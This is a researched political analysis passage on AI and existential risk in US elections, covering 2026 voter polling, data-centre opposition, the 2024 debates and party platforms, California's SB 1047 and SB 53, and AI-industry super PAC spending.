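| Echelon, June, 1,012 likely voters | Biggest issue facing the country, from a list | 1% first, 4% first or second | Cost of living, 29% first |
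| Pew, July, 2,779 registered voters | The one issue you most want House candidates to discuss, in your own words | Not among answers reaching 4% | Economic issues, 29% |

The May figures come from Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), and the July figures from Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026). Pew's open question is probably the fairest of the three for judging a campaign, because voters could name any topic they wanted to hear about, including future dangers, without a pollster having to list AI as an option.

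Polls that ask people to choose from a list of issues can't measure concern about an issue the list omits. Navigator Research first offered AI as an answer in May 2026, after leaving it out of four earlier rounds going back to February 2025. In April 2026, Pew Research Center asked people which of 13 national problems were very big ones. Its report *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026) has results for climate change, drug addiction and two kinds of terrorism, but AI was not one of the 13, so the survey did not measure whether Americans considered it a very big problem.

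AI did become more important to voters over the year. Blue Rose Research ranked it only 29th of 39 issues, but found that it had gained more importance in a year than any other. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026), a report for Navigator, found in September that 16 percent of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December, though still far behind the cost of living and jobs. The rise since December is a more useful comparison than the rise from about 1 percent in Navigator's May survey, which covered likely voters in contested districts and asked for the single most important issue.

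Lack of exposure does not explain AI's low rankings. In a June survey, Narrative Strategies (2026) found that 48 percent of registered voters had recently seen, read or heard a lot about AI, compared with 36 percent for health care cost and access. Yet a few weeks later, health care was among the leading answers to Pew's open-ended question, at 5 percent, and AI was not.

Congressional staff also expected voters to care more about other issues than AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* asked senior staffers which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Only 6 percent included AI and data centres, while 93 percent included inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staffers gave almost the same answers about AI.

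### Data centres in the midterm elections

By November, the staffers looked wrong about data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from exit polls that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Large majorities in cities, suburbs and the countryside did not want one in their own community.

A majority is far more than 1 percent, but this question was much easier to say yes to, because a voter could call ten things major factors without ranking them. According to CBS News (2026), corruption and the cost of living were each major factors for about nine in ten voters. When voters had to choose a top issue from a list, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy. Data centres mattered to many people, but few seem to have voted mainly because of them.

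Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of fear that AI threatens humanity. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 65 percent of 1,000 adults surveyed in August opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain their views in their own words, respondents most often cited the environment (28 percent), followed by quality of life (15 percent), distrust of AI and its industry (13 percent) and the cost of utilities (10 percent). One of the distrustful respondents wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone used it on a massive scale, but that concern could refer to anything from faulty software to human extinction.

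Views on AI and on local data centres still overlap. CBS News found that a majority of voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed local data centres. Those who thought AI would help society were more open to them. For some people, a planning dispute may be the only practical way to object to AI, since a town council can refuse a building permit but cannot do anything about superintelligence.

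### Jobs and children

In the Blue Rose Research surveys, jobs worried people more consistently than any other effect of AI. 79 percent of respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, and 77 percent that whole industries would disappear faster than new ones could replace them. Fewer, 56 percent, were concerned that AI would take a job from them or a relative within a year. Polls on AI catastrophe show a similar pattern, with people readily accepting that something bad could happen on a large scale. But workers can picture losing a job, and candidates can offer them something specific in response, such as health insurance.

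Large majorities support regulating AI to protect children. Echelon Insights found that 68 percent of likely voters would support a law restricting AI to people over 16, with 18 percent against. Supporters may have been thinking of homework, loneliness or sexual content, but the question did not measure respondents' reasons or how much the issue mattered to them.

A voter who names "AI" as an issue could mean any of these concerns. If 1 percent of voters choose AI as the biggest issue, fewer than 1 percent are choosing it because they fear extinction, since some of them must be thinking about jobs or electricity bills. The same applies to the 16 percent who named AI as a policy priority in September. Since 2023 the public has become more hostile to AI in several ways that have little to do with the Statement on AI Risk, so a campaigner who cites that hostility as concern about extinction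 is counting people who are worried about other things.

### Indifference or lack of choice

One explanation for AI's low rankings is that voters do not care much about it. They have heard plenty about AI and many think it will be harmful, but when they can raise any issue, they still talk about prices, immigration and bad leadership. On this view, candidates who ignored AI in 2024 judged public opinion correctly. The exit polls lend this explanation some support. CBS News found that most Republicans did not want a data centre nearby, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

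The alternative explanation is that voters have had no reason to think of AI as a political issue, because the parties have not offered different policies on it. The best evidence for this is a July survey in which Pew asked people which party they agreed with on each of 12 subjects. On AI, 22 percent chose the Democrats, 23 percent the Republicans and 51 percent neither. The next highest figure for "neither" was 33 percent, on the budget deficit. Boudreau likewise found in September that many Americans trusted neither party to handle AI and data centres.

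An issue can matter in elections even when few voters rank it first. In Navigator Research's May 2026 survey, abortion was the top issue for 1 percent of likely voters in battleground districts, the same share as AI. In Gallup's July survey, less than 0.5 percent named guns. Both issues have shaped American campaigns for decades because the parties take clear and opposite positions on them and some voters will reject a candidate over either one. The parties had not taken such clear positions on AI that year.

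Data centres offer the closest test of what voters do when given a choice. Talking Points Memo reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting their construction. Many Democratic candidates campaigned against the centres, and opponents of data centres favoured the Democrat for the House by 48 percent to 25. That is partly because Democrats were already more opposed, at 76 percent compared with 52 percent of Republicans. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, but a single survey cannot show that the issue changed anyone's vote. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, from a poll for Climate Power, a campaign group with an interest in that result.

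Blue Rose Research tested more than a thousand political videos and found that populist attacks on those who gain from AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. Its sample script warns that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years and promises each displaced worker a new job. The result suggests that a candidate can win votes by campaigning on AI, although people surveyed right after watching a video may respond differently from voters who have been through months of a campaign.

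Lack of choice explains the 2026 evidence on AI as a whole better than indifference does, but the case is much weaker for existential risk. Politicians could connect data centres to local grievances and jobs to household income, but they can't do either with extinction. Indifference and lack of choice can also reinforce each other. A campaign manager who sees AI polling at 1 percent will leave it out of speeches, and voters who never hear about it in speeches will keep naming other issues. To break that cycle, a candidate would have to spend time on the issue before it rose in the polls. None of these surveys included a choice between two candidates with different policies on superintelligence, so the results don't show whether such a candidate would gain any votes.

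## Debates, platforms and candidates in the 2024 campaign

In the two presidential debates of the 2024 general election, the candidates mentioned AI once, when Kamala Harris talked about beating China. Both parties discussed AI in their platforms, and Donald Trump told an interviewer that it was maybe the most dangerous thing there was, but neither campaign built an appeal to voters around the danger.

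### The Republican primary debates

AI had looked like a plausible subject for the primaries. In August 2023, before the first Republican debate, the Washington Examiner ran a daily series on key issues and the candidates' positions on them, and devoted one day to AI.

AI came up only as an insult at the Republican debate in Milwaukee on 23 August 2023. Eight candidates took part without Trump, who was far ahead in the polls. According to the American Presidency Project's transcript, *Republican Candidates Debate in Milwaukee, Wisconsin* (2023), the moderators asked for a show of hands on whether human behaviour was causing climate change. Vivek Ramaswamy, an entrepreneur, called the climate change agenda a hoax and said he was the only person on the stage who was not "bought and paid for". Chris Christie, a former governor of New Jersey, drew laughter from the audience when he replied that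 he had had enough of "a guy who sounds like ChatGPT standing up here".

Christie presumably meant that Ramaswamy sounded fluent and rehearsed. He didn't have to explain the joke nine months after ChatGPT's release, so the product, at least, had reached mainstream politics.

The moderators, Bret Baier and Martha MacCallum of Fox News, asked nothing about AI. MacCallum did ask Christie whether, as president, he would tell Americans what the government knew about possible encounters with unidentified flying objects.

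In the second debate, at the Reagan Library in California on 27 September, moderator Dana Perino of Fox News asked Christie about AI and jobs. She told him that 22 percent of American workers feared losing their jobs to a robot, and asked whether he would retrain people who lost work to AI, "and to do what?" (American Presidency Project, *Republican Candidates Debate in Simi Valley, California*, 2023).

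Christie supported retraining workers through county colleges and local programmes, but did not say what jobs they would retrain for. He was more interested in AI as an opportunity. He said earlier waves of innovation had created kinds of work nobody had thought of, and Americans could not be afraid of the next one. He said that as president he would get the government "the hell off" innovators' backs, whereas four months earlier Republican and Democratic senators had discussed licensing AI companies with Sam Altman.

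No other candidate got to answer. Doug Burgum, the governor of North Dakota, who had built a software company, tried to join in a few minutes later, when the moderators had moved on to TikTok and then to Ukraine. "The question is on technology," he said, and Perino warned that she would have to cut his microphone. He later complained that the moderators had asked about technology without asking the only candidate who had worked in it.

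The debate's reference to an existential threat also came from Burgum, who said that Americans should worry less about climate change than about Biden's climate policies, which were "actually the existential threat to America's future".

Perino came closest to the general problem of overlooked dangers in a question to Senator Tim Scott. She said that nobody in the 2000 presidential debates had asked Al Gore or George W. Bush about Al Qaeda, which killed nearly 3,000 people a year later. She then asked Scott what had prepared him to protect the country in a crisis, rather than which danger the candidates of 2023 were overlooking, and he listed his Senate committees.

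### The general election debates

When Biden and Trump debated in Atlanta on 27 June 2024, CNN's moderators asked nothing about AI. Biden attacked Trump for leaving the Paris climate agreement, saying that "the only existential threat to humanity is climate change".

Taken literally, Biden's answer meant that neither nuclear war nor AI was an existential threat. He was probably not ranking dangers carefully, since he was attacking his opponent at the time. But eight months earlier he had signed an executive order requiring companies to report on models able to evade human control, and viewers could not have learned from his answer that his government took that possibility seriously.

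The Center for AI Policy had hoped the debate would address AI. Two days beforehand it circulated quotations from Trump about how frightening AI was, and on the night it published *AI Concerns Absent From the Presidential Debate* (2024). Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said that both candidates had previously acknowledged AI's dangers and that voters deserved to hear their plans. The group campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, so it would have wanted a question whatever the public thought, but it was right that the debate did not cover concerns about AI.

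Biden left the race on 21 July, and Harris debated Trump in Philadelphia on 10 September. In an exchange about tariffs, she accused Trump of selling China American chips that helped it modernise its military. She said the United States should win the competition for the twenty-first century, which meant investing in American technology "so that we win the race on A.I., on quantum computing". Trump replied that China had bought its chips from Taiwan, but he did not address AI.

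Harris's mention of AI in the ABC debate was the first by a candidate in a general election presidential debate, according to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024). It was a milestone for AI as a political subject but a poor sign for attention to existential risk, because Harris presented AI as a contest to win and said nothing about what might go wrong if somebody won it. The Center for AI Policy pointed out that ABC's moderators had not asked either candidate about AI.

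Trump warned that night that the country was heading for a third world war, and that nuclear weapons would make it unlike any other. Between them, the three presidential debaters discussed two of the dangers that experts on existential risk usually list, climate change and nuclear war.

The vice-presidential candidates, JD Vance and Tim Walz, debated on 1 October. The CBS moderators asked about Iran, Hurricane Helene, immigration, abortion, school shootings, housing and the 2020 election. They did not ask about AI, although Vance had stronger and more developed opinions on regulating it than either presidential candidate had expressed in a debate.

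### The two party platforms

The Republican Party (2024) dedicated its platform "To the Forgotten Men and Women of America." Gradient Flow's *AI and Technology in the 2024 DNC Platform* reports that the Republican platform has a little over 5,000 words and the Democratic platform has more than 41,000.

The Republican platform's main statement on AI is two sentences long and doesn't call AI dangerous. It appears in a passage on innovation that also covers cryptocurrency and space. R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* quotes the statement, in which the party promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order", accusing it of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

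The promise was "tucked inside" the Republican platform, as Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024) put it, but it was the most consequential line about AI that either party wrote that year, because Trump carried it out on his first day in office. GZERO Media noted that Republicans had not explained how the order did harm or what AI policy based on free speech would involve. They also did not say whether they would keep any of the order, such as the rule that companies report tests of whether their AI could help with biological weapons, so a voter who wanted less political interference in chatbots and more weapons testing could not tell whether the party agreed.

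Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, saw the pledge as a predictable backlash. He thought Biden had overreached by making AI law through an executive order instead of through Congress. Someone very worried about catastrophic risk could share this objection to Biden's method.

Democrats published their platform on 18 August, the eve of their convention. Axios' *Democrats unveil 2024 platform ahead of convention kickoff* (2024) reported that the party's committee had written it before Biden withdrew, and that it still referred to his goals for a second term. The platform is therefore better evidence of what Biden's party thought than of what Harris wanted to campaign on.

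GZERO Media counted three mentions of AI in the Democratic platform, about investment in research and jobs, military technology, and regulation. That count is too low, since Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* also found a call to ban voice impersonations. The article complained that Democrats otherwise seemed to be relying on voluntary guidelines and best practices. Gradient Flow describes the Democratic text as detailed on AI, with an emphasis on safety, ethics and public welfare.

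| | Republican passage on AI | Democratic platform |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Repeal Biden's 2023 order | Close the gap between the pace of innovation and the rules; voluntary guidelines; ban voice impersonations |
| What AI should serve | Free speech and human flourishing | Scientific research, jobs, public welfare |
| Military use | Not mentioned | Invest in AI and unmanned systems |
| Rival countries | Not mentioned | Stop countries hostile to democratic values from shaping the future |

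The Democrats' proposed ban on voice impersonations was a response to calls that thousands of people in New Hampshire received in January 2024, in which a synthetic version of Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden asked Congress for a ban in his State of the Union address that March. The promise to close the gap between innovation and regulation is less specific and could cover almost any policy, from licensing the largest models to publishing advice.

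These summaries cannot establish that either platform omits existential risk, which would take a search of both full texts. *Democratic platform bullish on climate action, down on Big Oil* (Quiñones, 2024) quoted a July draft of the Democratic platform that called the climate crisis "an existential threat", the same danger Biden had named in Atlanta.

### Trump and Vance outside the debates

Trump used much stronger language about AI in interviews than his party did in its platform. The Center for AI Policy's *Memo* (2024) quotes him telling Fox Business in February that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there of anything", because there was no real solution. He called it "so scary" and said somebody had to do something about it fast.

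Trump's warnings about AI were much of the time about fraud and impersonation, though his words could have come from a signer of the Statement on AI Risk. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Logan Paul that AI was alarming, and gave the example of a fake video in which he promoted a product, with his voice and lip movements perfectly imitated. He also briefly raised existential risk, mentioning people who say that AI will take over the human race. He called it powerful stuff and said they would see how it all worked out, neither accepting the idea nor dismissing it. He was more definite that the country would need far more electricity to compete with China.

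Trump had also promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. His promise to cancel the order could be consistent with his call for fast action on AI if the danger he saw was deception, since the order mostly dealt with other things. It is harder to reconcile with a fear of AI in general, because the order was the main federal rule on the most powerful models.

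In his July speech accepting the nomination, Trump talked at length about beating China economically but, according to GZERO Media, did not mention AI. In August he accused Harris of using AI to fake a picture of the crowd meeting her plane in Detroit, although thousands of people had been there.

Vance was more consistent. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, days before Trump chose him, he said that the heads of large technology companies often came to Congress to warn of AI's terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation. He worried that rules written under that pressure would benefit the leading companies. Earlier that year he had acknowledged that AI carried risks, called left-wing bias one of the biggest, and recommended open-source AI as the answer.

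Vance's point about incumbents is serious, because a licensing system like the one Altman proposed in 2023 would cost a start-up a much larger share of its income than it would cost OpenAI. But a company can gain from a rule and still be right about the danger, so the argument is more relevant to how the rules are written than to whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Vance's preferred remedy also makes misuse harder to prevent, because a developer cannot withdraw a published model from someone trying to build a weapon.

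### Harris and the minor candidates

Harris had more experience of AI policy than any other major candidate. As vice president, she met the heads of the leading AI companies in May 2023 and spoke for the administration in London that November, where she broadened the term "existential" to include harm to individuals. Scientific American's *AI in the Election Is about More Than Just Misinformation* credited her with making the idea more concrete.

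Kamala Harris did not emphasize her work on AI as a candidate. Chakravorti (2024), in *If Kamala Harris Was the Czar of Anything, It Would Be AI*, found that the page introducing her on her campaign website left it out. Republicans had spent years calling her the "border czar", but he thought she had really led on AI. He urged her to campaign on it, though he conceded that it might not have the same political resonance as the border.

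Kamala Harris's convention speech contained one line on AI, promising that America would lead the world "into the future on space and artificial intelligence" and that China would not win the competition for the century. She used nearly the same wording in the debate three weeks later. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia who had gone back to university to study AI, told GZERO Media that she had struck the right balance between competitiveness and guardrails.

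Beyer was more direct about extinction than anyone on either ticket. In a Time interview quoted by the Center for AI Policy, he said that Congress could not ignore the end of humanity while thoughtful people such as Geoffrey Hinton worried about it, even if the chance was one in a thousand. He said that events that unlikely do happen, and gave hurricanes as an example. A cautious politician could adopt this reasoning without believing that disaster is probable, but it leaves open how much to spend and which other one-in-a-thousand dangers deserve the same treatment.

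Some minor candidates engaged with AI in more depth than the nominees but got little attention. Ramaswamy argued in 2023 that the developer of an algorithm should be liable for the harm it did to others, as a company is for chemicals it dumps in somebody else's river. That argument would have been a substantial answer to Perino's question, but she had asked Christie instead. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, served on OpenAI's board until he ran for president. He did not qualify for the first debate and left the race in October 2023.

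A super PAC supporting Dean Phillips, the Minnesota congressman who challenged Biden in the Democratic primaries, had a company build a chatbot that answered voters' questions in his voice. OpenAI, whose model the chatbot used, suspended the developer in January 2024 for breaking its rule against political campaigning.

### Why the candidates said so little

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire calls AI policy "a total nonfactor" in the 2024 election. The simplest explanation is that other subjects competed for attention. The third Republican debate took place on 8 November 2023, a month after Hamas attacked Israel. In Rev's *RNC Third Republican Presidential Primary Debate Transcript*, Lester Holt of NBC opens with Trump's hold on the party and moves directly to Gaza, hostages and Iran. An opinion researcher quoted by The Verge in 2026 said that the top issues leave limited room for others,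 and that a new issue needs an acute or powerful concern behind it to gain attention. AI had no such concern behind it nationally even in 2026, which fits the polls on what voters thought most important.

A shortage of time does not fully explain the lack of a question about AI. Fox's moderators spent part of one debate on UFOs. At the end of the other, Perino asked the candidates to write down which of their rivals should be "voted off the island", and they refused. Either moment could have gone to a question about AI, but the people choosing the questions evidently did not expect viewers to miss one.

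AI's worst harms also seemed remote, whereas moderators could point to recent disasters when they asked about climate change. In Milwaukee, they introduced their climate question with a wildfire in Maui that had left more than a thousand people unaccounted for, the first tropical storm to hit California in 84 years, and an ocean temperature of 101 degrees off Florida. Then they played a video from a young conservative who said climate was his generation's main concern. A question about AI and extinction could draw on open letters and testimony, but not on a disaster. Viewers may accept a warning about a distant catastrophe more readily after seeing smaller versions of it on the news.

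Perino's example of Al Qaeda, however, shows that visible harm does not always get a danger into a debate. The group had bombed two American embassies in 1998, killing more than 200 people, yet the moderators in 2000 did not ask about it. The example is also a reason not to treat the silence about AI risk in 2024 as evidence of the risk's size. McGuire predicts that AI will be the most important issue of the 2028 election because its disruptive effects will have arrived by then, so he too assumes that voters respond to what has already happened.

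When people connected AI with the election, they usually meant fake videos and voices. The New Republic collected examples of the alarm. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in 2023 that the 2024 elections would be a mess because social media companies were not protecting people from false AI-generated material. The Brookings Institution held frequent discussions on AI and disinformation. Pew Research Center's *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI* found that most Americans were worried about AI's effect on the campaign. In another Pew survey, reported in the Ash Center's *The apocalypse that wasn't* (2024), nearly eight times as many people expected AI to be used mostly for bad purposes in the election as expected it to be used mostly for good.

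AI did less damage to the election than many had feared. Harvard's Ash Center, which studies democracy, concluded that the "death of truth" had not arrived, at least not because of AI, and that campaigns were using the technology for dull but useful work such as translation. Concern about deepfakes explains much of what candidates, especially Trump, meant when they called AI frightening. It does not explain why existential risk was absent from the general election debates, because the moderators did not ask about deepfakes either.

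The effect of the lack of a party divide is harder to judge. Pew found that people in both parties worried about AI and the election, and in 2023 senators from both had warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. Even in 2026, according to The Verge, 55 percent of the politicians who opposed large data centres were Republicans and 45 percent were Democrats. A candidate gains little by attacking an opponent over a fear that voters on both sides share, unless the opponent has done something to make it worse.

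Trump had given Harris an opening to challenge him on AI safety. He had promised to repeal the executive order under which companies reported their safety tests to the government, even though he had called AI the most dangerous thing out there. The Republican platform included the promise two months before they debated. To use it, Harris would have had to explain what the order did and why it mattered in a minute or two, to viewers who had not asked. She instead talked about winning the race with China, on which Trump did not disagree with her.

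## Campaign groups, companies and money: from SB 1047 to the 2026 midterms

Candidates in 2024 said little about AI risk, but organised groups had been pressing politicians on it since the spring of 2023. The groups that wanted politicians to give more attention to catastrophic risk were mostly small non-profits. The companies and investors who opposed strict rules were far richer, but they did not form political committees focused on AI until 2025. Before that, the two sides fought over SB 1047, a California bill that got further than any congressional bill to regulate catastrophic AI risk.

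### Campaigners, fellows and lobbyists

The Center for AI Safety, which had published the Statement on AI Risk, lobbied through a separate Action Fund, because US tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do. The Center for AI Policy drafted its own federal bill in April 2024, which would have created an agency to license the most powerful models. The AI Policy Institute commissioned polls, including the one with the 86 percent figure.

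Donors also paid for people to work inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, placed fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies and paid their salaries. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, which has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority and gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had also invested in Anthropic. Politico's reporting in October 2023 made this arrangement controversial. Critics said that one billionaire's worries were shaping the advice Congress received, and that AI licensing would protect leading companies in which people around Open Philanthropy had a stake.

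Horizon replied that it did not select fellows for their views on existential risk or direct their work. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had also supported a group of AI fellows in Congress, through a scientific association. Such funding can influence which memos a senator reads, and outsiders have almost no way to measure that influence. But the Senate roadmap of May 2024 imposed no safety requirements, so even if donors concerned about existential risk had captured Congress, they gained little from it. Donors also did not keep every AI safety group funded, and the Center for AI Policy ran out of money and closed in 2025.

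Federal lobbying disclosures give a rough idea of the companies' resources. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's reported spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, reported more than $24 million in 2024. The filings do not separate spending on AI risk from spending on copyright, chips or other issues, so they don't show how much a company spent on fighting or promoting safety rules.

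### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. A California State Senate press release lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as one of the bill's co-sponsors. In California, co-sponsors can be outside groups that help draft and promote a bill. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, traces some of the bill's concepts to Biden's 2023 executive order.

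The most obvious borrowing was the threshold. In the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with any that developers could expect to perform about as well. Wiener later dropped the second test and required that a model also cost more than $100 million. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that the bill also covered modified versions of such models if a third party had spent $10 million or more on them. Below that sum, the original developer kept some responsibility for what others made from its model. This worried companies such as Meta that let anyone download their models.

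The bill's text, published by the California Legislature, would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down promptly and completely and to have a written safety and security protocol. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a summary in a database of AI laws, also lists annual audits, a regulatory board, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the state attorney general could have held developers liable for harm, and the shutdown duty applied only to models they directly controlled. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which developers could not switch off.

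The bill addressed catastrophic risk as US legislation usually defines it. Its "critical harms" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a model acting with little human supervision. The last of these covered loss of control, though on a far smaller scale than extinction. Wiener preferred to talk about misuse. He told KQED that people were already trying to cause such harms, and that the question was whether AI would make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon.

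### Supporters, opponents and two kinds of poll

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, and Elon Musk joined them in August 2024. Anthropic first asked for changes. After Wiener removed a proposed state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

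OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. OpenAI said Congress, not individual states, should set the rules. This was consistent with Sam Altman's request for a federal licensing system in May 2023, but by August 2024 there was no prospect of Congress creating one, and the bill would not have required a licence. Some academics also objected, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who feared it would harm open models and university research.

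The most damaging opposition came from California Democrats in Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the bill leaned heavily towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination and misinformation, which was the distraction argument of 2023 applied to a bill. Congress had not regulated existential risk from AI itself, but Lofgren and seven colleagues urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

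The bill still passed comfortably, with final votes of 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30 to 9 in the Senate the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

Each side had its own polling on SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute found that 59 percent of Californians supported the bill in July and 70 percent in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. The institute told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. The Chamber warned respondents of a new state agency, of start-ups paying tens of millions of dollars in fines, and of jobs leaving California. The Chamber's wording was more slanted, and the agency was no longer in the bill. But if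 the description can move support by 30 or 40 points, most respondents had no firm opinion about the bill, and the governor had little to fear from voters whether he signed or vetoed it.

### Newsom's veto and what SB 53 kept

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be "equally or even more dangerous". In a passage quoted by The Decoder, he also objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a risky setting. But he also wrote that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, according to California Compute, a website about the bill.

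The two objections imply opposite remedies. If small models are just as dangerous, the state should regulate more developers, including start-ups with far less money for compliance. If the bill was already too strict with large models, the state should regulate less. Newsom could have combined them by regulating risky uses instead of models, as the second objection suggests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in his newsletter, thezvi, that this approach fails for the most capable systems, because once a company has built an unsafe one, nobody can enforce limits on what users do with it, let alone on what the system does. His reply is strong for loss of control and for models that anyone can download, but weaker for a hiring program or a medical chatbot, where regulators can easily find and fine the employer or hospital.

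Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. In the meantime, an expert group appointed by Newsom and co-led by Fei-Fei Li had recommended that the state focus on making companies disclose more.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
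| Safety plan | Required before training | Must publish it and follow it |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits over harm | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

The new law also protects employees who report dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model evading its developer's control. Newsom signed the law even though it used the same computing threshold he had criticised in 2024. The duties attached to the threshold had become much lighter, which suggests that the burden on companies had been a larger obstacle than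 the threshold.

### From endorsements to super PACs

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, announced in July 2024 that they were backing Trump. Their reasons included AI rules, cryptocurrency and a proposed tax on unrealised gains. Musk had endorsed Trump a few days earlier and went on to spend more than a quarter of a billion dollars on the election. He wanted Newsom to sign SB 1047, while Andreessen Horowitz was fighting it, so funding Trump did not indicate whether a donor took AI catastrophe seriously.

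The AI investors modeled their approach on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided that it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Fairshake spent over $40 million in 2024 against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Brown lost, and other politicians could conclude that opposing the industry might lead to their own defeat.

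Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, copied the design. Its lead committee funds Think Big to support Democrats and American Mission to support Republicans, and shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Citation Needed, which tracks technology money in politics. The network wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Existential risk was part of the dispute from the beginning. A Washington Post report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, said the group aimed to quash the technology industry's debate over whether AI might overpower humanity.

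By late October 2026, Leading the Future had received about $125.79 million, according to the federal filings cited in Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and their firm gave $50 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Those five contributions make up more than 99 percent of the total.

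Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. The restriction matters legally, but Anthropic's money can pay for the group's other work and so free up other donors' money for campaigns.

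The charge of undue influence had returned. It involved much larger sums and applied to both camps. Disclosure was also incomplete. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that the Campaign Legal Center alleged American Mission and Think Big each sent over 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware companies, which were registered on the same day and used mail centres as their addresses. According to the complaint, this concealed who was making the advertisements.

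Spending totals for the whole election depend on what is counted. A tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives over $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future, or $117 million together. Some of the gap is spending on state races, including over $2 million by Leading the Future on the Florida governor's race. Even the larger total was less than Fairshake's $166 million and about a quarter of the $445 million that NDTV Profit attributes to Musk.

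### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman with a degree in computer science. He was the lead sponsor of the state's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards (WYSU, 2026). In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. His programme included independent safety tests for frontier models, a possible kill switch if development turned catastrophic, and a tax on AI to pay people whose jobs it replaced. No other candidate with comparable backing made AI safety as central to their campaign.

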